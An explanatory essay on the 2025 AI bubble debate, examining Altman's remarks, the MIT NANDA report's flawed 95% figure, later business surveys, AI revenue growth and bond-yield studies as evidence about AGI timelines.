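# The 2025 AI bubble debate and what weak business returns say about AGI timelines

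## August 2025: Altman's bubble remark and the MIT report on company AI projects

The AI bubble debate of 2025 was about whether investors were paying too much for the companies that build and supply artificial intelligence. A bubble is a period when asset prices are far higher than the assets' future earnings will justify. The debate soon became tied to an older one about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary and some also require economic effects. Some forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, which is AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whatever its abilities. A person's AI timeline is their estimate of when either will arrive, ideally expressed as a probability distribution rather than a single year.

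Two news stories in mid-August 2025 linked the debate about an AI bubble to the debate about AGI timelines. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. A few days later the business press picked up a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the report, 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Technology shares fell the next day. Some could take the two stories as evidence against AGI within a few years, because the head of the best-known AI company appeared to see a bubble and its business customers appeared to be getting nothing for their money. The strength of that evidence depends on what Altman said and what the MIT group measured.

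### What Altman said

On Thursday 14 August, ten reporters had dinner with Altman and other OpenAI executives at a restaurant in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* is a first-hand account by one of the reporters, who thought the company was doing damage control. The week before, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, a new family of models, and angered many users by cutting off the older models at the same time.

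Nolan (2025) collected Altman's remarks about money in *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*. Altman thought that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He compared the moment to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s, when investors bid up the price of internet companies before a crash, and pointed out that the internet really had been a big deal. In a bubble, he said, "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". He said some startups with three staff were raising hundreds of millions of dollars at "insane" valuations, and that some investors would lose money. He also said OpenAI would soon be spending trillions of dollars on data centres, whatever economists thought of it.

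All of this is about prices. An asset can be too expensive because the technology behind it will not work. It can also be too expensive because too many companies are chasing the same customers, or because the profits will go to a firm the investor didn't pick. Altman's complaint about three-person startups is of this second kind. A month later Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, separated the question of whether AI will work from the question of whether it is overpriced even more plainly. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that AI would transform the economy and that "we're also in a bubble", in which many people would lose a lot of money.

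Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, read Altman more narrowly still, as talking only about private startups and not about the listed companies whose shares fell the following week. That fits Altman's examples, but he did say "investors as a whole", so the reading is probably too narrow. (Altman also had an obvious interest in the cheerful half of his message, since OpenAI was looking for ways to finance those data centres. His enthusiasm is weak evidence that AGI is near. But nobody can fairly quote the gloomy half as an admission that it is far away.)

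### The fall in technology shares

The fall came on Tuesday 19 August. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* reproduces the closing figures from a news report. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%, its largest one-day drop since 1 August, and the broader S&P 500 lost 0.7%. Among the favourites of the AI boom, the chip company Nvidia lost 3.5% and the data-analysis firm Palantir lost 9.4%. On Wednesday, Nvidia fell only 0.14% and Palantir 1.1%, according to KEYT.

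Nolan (2025) wrote in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that the MIT report appeared to have sparked the selling "in part" and that Altman's comments had "potentially" deepened it. By Thursday, the headline of Kahn's column omitted these qualifications.

The S&P 500 was on course for a third straight loss on the Tuesday, according to AP's *Palantir, Nvidia and other AI stars dim as Wall Street falls further* (2025), after setting a record the week before. The slide therefore began on the previous Friday, before the MIT report had made headlines in the business press. The investors quoted in Reuters' *US tech-stock stumble shows vulnerability in AI trade* (2025) had other reasons to sell. Technology shares had risen more than 50% since April and cost about 30 times the next year's expected earnings, and many funds held the same few names. August and September are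 on average the worst months for American shares, and the head of the US central bank was due to give a speech on the Friday that might disappoint people hoping for lower interest rates. Kahn adds that earlier surveys with similarly bad numbers for AI pilots had not hurt the market, which suggests that investors were already nervous when this one reached them.

Nobody can confidently divide a 1.4% fall among these causes, but the division hardly matters for AGI timelines. Even if the two headlines caused the whole fall, that would show how traders reacted to them and add nothing to the evidence in the MIT report.

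### What the MIT group measured

The report came from Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI), a spin-off from the MIT Media Lab. The project designs protocols that let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, find one another and work together.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is based on material gathered between January and June 2025 from interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of just over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), the Fortune article that spread the 95% figure, instead cites 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Kahn repeated those numbers three days later, and neither writer explains where they came from.

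The MIT report's summary opens with the famous claim that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Two sentences later, it says that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value. The report later says that 5% of custom AI tools reach production, and then that 5% of enterprises have AI built into their work at scale. These are four different claims. A company can, for example, drop nine of its ten pilots and still do very well out of the tenth.

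Only one chart in the report looks like a source for the number. It follows two sorts of tool through three stages, where a pilot is a limited trial inside a company before full use:

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom tools, built for a task or embedded in company systems | 60% | 20% | 5% |

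So the 95% seems to be everything outside the bottom right-hand cell, and most of it consists of organisations that never tried. Eighty in every hundred had not piloted a custom tool. Twenty had, and five of those succeeded, which gives a success rate among firms that ran pilots of

$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%.$$

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, centres his critique on this correction. It seems to apply to the report as well as to the copycat headlines, because Challapally and colleagues themselves describe their chart as showing a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

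 The correction therefore applies to the authors as much as to the newspapers.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the chart has no note on whether every column uses the same base. The MIT report's summary counts "organizations" at each stage, so 5 out of 20 is the natural reading, but the report never confirms it.

The top row of the table got far less attention. About 40% of organisations had put a general chatbot into use, or four in five of those that had piloted one. Workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Challapally and colleagues set this aside because, they argued, chatbots mainly raise individual productivity and not profit. They may be right about reported profit, but a firm whose staff get more done may still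 be getting some return.

### Three firms out of 52

The MIT report describes the chart's figures as "directionally accurate based on individual interviews". Wiblin infers that the 5% rests on the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three, the rate is 5.8%, and the exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 1% to 16%.

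The corrected figure is no more reliable. Only about ten firms, a fifth of the 52, had pilots, and three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Both intervals also assume a random sample, but the study covered organisations willing to talk about their AI projects. Wiblin says that the study is too weak to teach anybody anything about AI, but also that its real headline should be that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit. These claims are inconsistent, and the first is closer to the truth.

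The report's test of success is also demanding and vague. A note under the chart defines success as a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss), as remarked on by users or executives. Wiblin points out that a project that broke even would fail this test, and so would one on course to pay off next year. Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton business school, concludes in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that a project can miss this standard and still have returns well above zero. He also noticed that the interviewers' list of questions includes one on whether the organisation had seen measurable returns from any generative AI. The answers would have settled whether the organisations in this sample had seen such returns, but the report does not include them.

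Wiblin describes the test as a marked and sustained effect within six months, which combines two separate passages. The note under the chart has no time limit. The six months come from an appendix, where the authors define success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. They write there that they measured return on investment six months after the pilot. It is unclear which definition produced the 5%. If the six-month rule applied, the pilots must have finished by the end of 2024, because the study ended in June 2025, and the results describe what companies managed with models from 2024 or earlier.

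Challapally and colleagues also write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others, because the overall rate would have to lie between 33% and 67%, so it could not be 25%, let alone 5%. "Deployment" may be a looser standard here, or these may not be success rates. A later table lists almost the same two numbers under the heading "% of Deployments", and they add up to about 100, which suggests that they are shares of a single total.

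### The authors' caveats and their interests

*The GenAI Divide* calls its findings preliminary. It warns that the sample may not represent all kinds of company or region, that definitions of success varied between organisations, and that six months may be too short to judge a complex system, so the true success rate could be higher. But its sentence about 95% of organisations has no hedge.

The report's authors also had something to gain. They say the problem is that current tools do not learn from feedback or remember context, and they recommend agent software that does, running on "frameworks like" NANDA's own. They advise companies to buy such systems instead of building them, and warn that time to do so is running out. According to Wiblin, all four authors have ties to NANDA and work on AI agents in some capacity, and the report has no conflict-of-interest statement, though its acknowledgements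 name the project. Kahn, who raised the same worry in the week of the sell-off, saw no sign that anyone had skewed the results. Such an interest is a reason to check the data, but outsiders could not get it. Even the report was behind a web form. Werbach filled in the form, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to a LinkedIn post. He called on the project to release the full data or retract the report.

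Some of the counter-evidence is no better. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, keeps a database of more than 130 companies that have reported gains from AI, so he argues that 95% of companies cannot be failing. But he admits that Futuriom looked for successes, and many thousands of companies have tried AI, so a list of 130 successes is compatible with almost any failure rate.

### What survives

The MIT report does support the modest claim that, in the first half of 2025, most organisations in a small, non-random sample had not yet tried a custom AI tool, and only a handful could point to a large effect from one. General chatbots had spread much faster, often without the employer's approval. The interviews also contain some believable detail about why. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer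 it. She would not trust ChatGPT with high-stakes contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

Werbach adds that projects are not necessarily succeeding just because the MIT report failed to show that most of them fail, and that there are good reasons to wonder whether the returns will justify the investment. Other surveys from the period also found many abandoned pilots. So companies may well have been earning little from AI in 2025, but that claim needs better evidence than this report, and even if it is true, what low earnings have to do with AGI is still an open question.

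Money could bear on AGI timelines in three ways. Business returns could indicate what AI can do, so that poor returns suggest weak systems. Market prices and company spending could serve as forecasts, since they reflect what investors and managers expect and when. Investment could also drive progress by paying for chips and researchers, in which case a crash would delay AGI even if the technology had been on course.

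## The view that weak business returns mean AGI is further away

The best argument for this view is based on hiring and doesn't depend on the 95% figure. Companies hire people all the time, and a good recruit is soon useful even where the files are disorganized and nobody has written down how anything works. If an AI system could learn a job as a person does, firms could adopt it at least as easily. They have not done so on any scale, so presumably no such system exists.

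The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that companies could integrate an AI worker more easily than a human one. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. A company could also copy an AI worker that had already proved itself, which would avoid the usual risk of hiring. Many people explain slow adoption by diffusion, the time a technology takes to spread through the economy. Patel calls this "cope". He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into a new economy at once, and argues that AGI could do whatever they do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions on a real substitute.

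Patel argues that the models lack the ability to keep learning on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (an immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. But no employer has to build a training pipeline before a person can do such a task, and next week the task will be different. Patel sees the same weakness in AI companies' spending on environments where models practice using a web browser or Excel. If models will soon teach themselves such things, the practice is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He accepts that it can be cheaper to teach common tools once, centrally, but most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

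Patel does expect AGI "in the next decade or two" and thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

Patel's diagnosis resembles that of Challapally and colleagues, who also blamed tools that do not learn from feedback. But they denied that model quality was the cause, because they thought better software around the models could supply the memory. Patel considers the inability to learn a deep defect of the models themselves. If Challapally and colleagues are right, closing the gap is an engineering job that might take a year or two, and the disappointing pilots imply a much shorter delay to AGI.

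Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, makes a more hostile version of the case. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2025) for *‘It’s almost tragic’*, in the week of the August sell-off, he called GPT-5 disappointing and said the whole market rested on the mistaken belief that scaling (building ever larger models) would solve everything. He thought the $2.7 trillion valuation of nearly 500 private AI companies made no sense given the sector's revenue, which he estimated at about $25 billion a year. But he was already arguing in 2012, when the sector had almost no revenue, that deep learning would not lead to AGI. The poor returns are consistent with his view of the models, though he bases that view on cognitive science, and he gave Lichtenberg no date for AGI.

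### From a missing ability to a date

If Patel is right that firms would quickly adopt an AI that learns as people do, then slow adoption shows that AGI did not exist in December 2025, which hardly anyone disputed. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires an estimate of how long that ability will take to build. Patel bases his estimate of five to ten years on a judgement about research, not on revenue figures. He reasons by analogy with how gradually models became good at learning from examples in a prompt.

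Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point more exactly. Let $W$ stand for weak business returns in 2025, and compare a world in which AGI arrives soon with one in which it arrives late:

$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid W)}{P(\text{late}\mid W)}=\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(W\mid\text{soon})}{P(W\mid\text{late})}$$

How much weak returns should change a forecast depends on how much more likely they are if AGI is far away than if it is near. If AGI were coming in 2030, perhaps a few more companies would already have been making good money from AI in early 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that weak returns had an 80% chance if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it is far away. Someone who began with a 30% probability that AGI is near should then lower it to about 28%. A large change makes sense only for someone who believes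 that abilities and profits rise together and gradually, so that a world five years from AGI already looks much richer than a world twenty years from it.

### Slow organisations

The usual reply is that business returns don't rise in step with AI capability. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work, argues that organisations are hard to change whatever the tool. An employee who drafts a report in half the time saves the firm nothing until somebody finds a use for the freed time.

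*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as people, firms and laws change. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who bought the first electric motors often just swapped one for the steam engine and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had put a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. Judging the electric motor by factory productivity in 1900 would therefore have badly underrated it.

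Patel answers the electricity example well by pointing out that AGI is by definition more like a competent employee, who can rearrange a factory, than like a motor, which cannot. His comparison with immigrants is weaker than he makes it sound. A surgeon trained abroad can wait years for a licence, and employers trust a newcomer partly because a person has references and can be sued. These barriers have little to do with ability, so they would probably slow the adoption of even AGI somewhat, most of all in medicine and law. But it is hard to believe that they would hold back a cheap and fully capable AI office worker for decades.

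How much slow adoption matters depends on what one is forecasting. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so slow adoption is direct evidence about when it will arrive. If firms need twenty years to reorganise, transformative AI may be twenty years off even with very capable models. AGI, when defined by abilities, could exist in a laboratory while the average firm is still sorting out data access, so slow adoption is evidence about AGI only if Patel is right that capable systems spread fast. Patel defines AGI as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, which partly explains why he gives revenue so much weight.

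### Better evidence on returns

Several larger surveys have appeared since the MIT report. Korst and Puntoni surveyed managers at large American firms for Wharton and a consultancy in *Accountable Acceleration* (2025). The last two editions of the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey are *The State of AI in 2025* (2025) and *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026). Its rival Bain published *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* (2026). The largest survey of executives is *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who worked with the central banks of Britain and Germany and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

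| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korst and Puntoni | June–July 2025 | 801 senior decision-makers at US firms with 1,000 or more staff | Overall return on generative AI so far | 74% positive |
| McKinsey | June–July 2025 | 1,993 people at all levels | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 39% yes |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Effect of AI on sales per employee over three years | 89% none |
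| Bain & Company | Finished April 2026 | 951 companies with revenue over $100 million | Measured cost savings from automation | Nearly 40% saved 10% or less |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Any positive effect of AI on operating profit | 37% yes |

The Wharton fieldwork began just as the MIT group finished collecting its material, so "95% zero return" and "74% positive" come from the same few months. Most of the difference lies in the question, because the 74% measures how satisfied the buyers were. Korst and Puntoni asked what the return had been "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", and they counted "major operational improvements" as a significantly positive return even without a financial gain. Among firms that measured returns, 46% tracked profit or loss from generative AI, and about as many tracked things like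 clicks and hours of use. Answers also differed by seniority, with 45% of vice-presidents and above reporting a significantly positive return, against 27% of the managers below them, whom Korst and Puntoni call "more realistic".

McKinsey's question about profit is stricter, and the share of respondents answering yes falls by half. Even this is a low bar, since any effect on profit counts. Only about 6% of respondents in 2026 credited AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit and also called its impact significant. Yet 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive. Mollick would predict this gap, but it could also mean that people overrate their own productivity.

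Yotzov and colleagues probably have the best sample. Their respondents were unpaid, except in Australia, and the American and British teams recruited executives by telephone to confirm their identities. They found that 69% of firms used AI but 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity, so at most about one in six AI-using firms had noticed any. But the question covered the previous three years, and the available models were much weaker for most of that time. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be welcome in a slow-growing economy but is far less than one would expect from AGI.

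Bain's result looks like failure mainly because it compares savings with companies' targets. The most common goal was to cut costs by 11% to 20%, and many companies fell short of it. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* also reports that 43% saved more than 10% and 14% saved more than 21%. The savings came from automation in general, including older software that follows fixed rules, so they don't measure the effect of generative AI alone. Bain & Company concludes that the technology worked but organisational problems held companies back, most commonly problems with data access. Bain sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and one of its own findings could support Patel's interpretation instead. Only 7% of companies ran fully autonomous agents, and the most common arrangement required human approval. Managers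 may insist on approval out of habit, or because the agents still make too many mistakes.

### How many firms use AI

Adoption figures vary even more than figures on returns. The official American source, the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, puts use at between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), while McKinsey's respondents put it at nearly nine in ten. Part of the gap arises because most firms are tiny and the Census figure counts each firm equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by the bureau's researchers, puts use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Yotzov and colleagues question both the high and low estimates, because people who answer paid internet surveys may not be executives and the Census form often reaches someone who doesn't know what the rest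 of the firm is doing.

A third kind of figure comes from payments. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives 55.9% for the same month, using data from the payments company Ramp. Ramp's sample is the businesses in its own transaction data rather than American firms in general.

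The trend in business AI use is clearer than its level. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, collects Census figures that rise from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In September 2025, during the bubble debate, a chart circulated because it seemed to show large companies giving up on AI. Use among firms with at least 250 staff had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so the old and new figures don't form a continuous series. On the new question, use among large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, so the earlier dip was either noise or very brief.

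### The same argument run on sales

Anyone who lengthens a timeline because customers report weak returns should be willing to shorten it when customers buy much more, as they have. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total grew more than fourfold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), which drew on the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

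These figures are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, whereas earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply. Even so, the two companies had combined annualized revenue of roughly $131 billion, about five times Marcus's estimate for the whole sector fourteen months earlier.

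Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was a factor of 10,000 below what AGI would earn. That overstated the gap even at the time, because 10,000 times $30 billion in revenue is $300 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of about 1,000 at the end of 2025 and about 230 by October 2026. Patel also expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which these two companies would reach if their revenue doubled once more.

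Sales measure what customers spend, and customers can overspend. In Bain's survey, 90% of companies were raising their automation budgets despite the missed targets. But the growth in sales is also a problem for the diffusion reply, because companies did not need decades of reorganisation before they bought AI in quantity. The clearest case is software, where 32% of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said their organisations had decided against buying some program or feature because coding agents could build it in-house. Under Patel's principle, firms should behave this way when a tool becomes good enough, so the sales figures support his premise about adoption but weaken his case for a long wait.

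### Returns and abilities from 2025 to 2026

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By this rough test, people who had concluded from weak returns that AI could not yet do most paid work from start to finish were correct.

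Thirteen months later Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same period, the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on profit fell from 39% to 37%. Weak returns had matched AI's level of ability in 2025 reasonably well, but they didn't indicate how fast it was about to rise, and a timeline depends mostly on that speed. McKinsey's fieldwork ended in June 2026, before the autumn's models came out, and profits take time to appear in the accounts. Next year's survey may well show a jump, but a signal that arrives a year late is not much use for forecasting, even if it is accurate.

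The test does not refute Patel's central claim. A freelance project comes with a brief and a set of files, so the agent never has to spend months learning one company's habits. Models could score far higher on the index and still be unable to learn on the job. The test also cannot show when AGI will arrive, only that one way of estimating how far away it is has missed a large change.

Some forecasters who moved their timelines in late 2025 gave reasons that had little to do with business returns. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, had shifted slightly towards later dates because AI companies were paying so many experts to write training examples, which suggested to him that the models still lacked the core of human learning. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model that December in which full automation of coding came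 about three years later than in its old one, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research along the way. Patel did cite revenue, which he took as proof that his earlier idea of AGI had been too narrow.

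## The view that market prices and company spending forecast when AGI will come

Business returns show results from the past year or two, while bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next ten or thirty years. Bond prices could therefore in principle reflect the approach of AGI before any company had earned much from it.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they turned into a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They looked at long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, which pushes the real rate up. Transformative AI would presumably bring either great wealth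 or catastrophe, so real rates should be high if investors think it likely.

### The interest-rate formula

In simplified form, the long-term real rate $r$ is

$$r = \rho + p + \gamma g.$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $p$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. (The 2023 post folds $p$ into $\rho$.) Suppose impatience is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1 and there is no risk of catastrophe. Ordinary growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data never passed 5%. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.

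Chow and colleagues thought these low rates meant either that investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, or that investors were badly mistaken and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. In the second case, they estimated, US government bonds alone would be mispriced by $1 trillion or more. They considered the first reading a reasonable default, and thought markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

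There is a case for the second reading. Investors who bet on AGI couldn't use their winnings if it killed them, and would have little use for them if it made goods abundant. They could profit earlier if other investors changed their minds, but that might take longer than most fund managers can hold a losing position.

A bigger problem is that the jump from 3% to 31% assumes everybody is certain. Uncertainty lowers $r$, partly because people save more as a precaution. Also, a bond's payment matters little to an owner who is already rich, so the futures in which nothing dramatic happens dominate its price. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that 30% growth starts now and an 80% chance that growth stays at 2%. Average growth is 7.6%, and putting that into the formula would give a rate of 8.6%. The proper calculation for a ten-year bond gives much less:

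$$r = 0.01-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\left(0.8\,e^{-0.2}+0.2\,e^{-3}\right)\approx 5.1\%.$$

Even a 20% chance that money becomes worthless within ten years adds only 2.2 percentage points, and a 50% chance within thirty years adds 2.3.

Effects of that size should be visible against a reliable baseline, but the formula doesn't supply one. With no AI at all, the settings above give a rate of 3%, almost twice the 30-year rate at the end of 2022. That 1.4-point error is as large as the effect of a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within thirty years. The low rates of 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors didn't think AGI within a decade was nearly certain, but they don't help much in determining whether investors put the chance at 5% or 15%.

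Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in historical data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Based on that pattern, the American ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year. They warn that the observations overlap and aren't independent. None of the four countries came near explosive growth, so applying the pattern to it requires a large extrapolation.

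### The rise in rates by 2026

The US 10-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If the whole rise reflected a new belief that savings might be worthless within ten years, investors would be giving that about a 12% chance.

AI expectations very probably do not explain the whole rise in yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation is not the main cause. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom. But *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to the volume of bonds that AI companies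 and governments are selling. Heavy borrowing raises rates even if lenders expect no unusual gains from AI.

Two episodes in autumn 2026 might have shown which of these explanations was right, but the evidence from them conflicts. In mid-October the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points (0.09 percentage points) in a day despite two high inflation reports. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to worries about AI. Three weeks later AI shares sold off, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concludes that government deficits are keeping yields high.

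### Bond yields around model releases

Many things move interest rates, so it makes more sense to look at how rates change around the days when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks the yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

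The formula implies that yields should rise if a new model brings transformative AI closer. Around model releases, yields instead fell, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier near the dates of 17 releases and later near the dates of 13. Yields fell mainly in the first group. In the second group they changed less, and the change was not statistically significant.

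To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. For the 17 model releases that brought forecasts forward, random dates gave equally extreme results about 0.7% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 4% of the time with 30. For all 30 releases, the figures were 4% and 13%. So many models came out in 2025 that every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of a release, which left no unaffected period for comparison with the longer window. They used a regression that separates overlapping releases by assuming that their effects add up. They also found similar falls in 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately, though with less precision.

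Nearly all the models in the literature's first tests were closed, meaning that only the developer can run or modify them freely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around 24 closed releases and rose by roughly ten around 23 open ones, so the overall effect was about zero. AGI forecasts, however, moved similarly around both kinds of release. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bond investors were responding to AI progress in general. They may care who will profit from it, or the release dates may happen to coincide with other news.

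### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi turn the fall in yields into a change in beliefs by running a more careful version of the formula backwards. They use the real rates implied for the period from ten to twenty years ahead, which fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. If $\gamma$ is 2 and nothing else changed, then either

$$\Delta g=-\frac{0.098}{2}=-0.049 \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta p=-0.098.$$

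So the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome here means a catastrophe or a world so rich that savings stop mattering. Changes in uncertainty seemed to play little part.

Over the 30 releases, these small numbers add up to 1.47 points off yearly growth, which would remove most of a 2% growth rate, or 2.93 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. A fall in that chance can't explain the whole effect, because investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93%. A chance that high would have added nearly three points to real rates in 2022, when the 30-year rate was 1.6% in total. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

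The 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and its abstract presented the falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced that abstract with one word, "No", in its post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The July 2026 version concludes that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to it. Both versions find that yields fall, but Andrews and Farboodi now put less trust in the model that led them to interpret the fall as pessimism about growth.

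### Why yields might fall on good news

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. By the US Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Reversing this calculation, Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points (or 101, according to a later note in the same post). On either figure, a nine-basis-point fall in yields around a model release would mean that investors had raised their growth forecasts by about 0.01 points. Under Andrews and Farboodi's model, a similar fall would mean that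 investors had cut their forecasts by 0.049 points.

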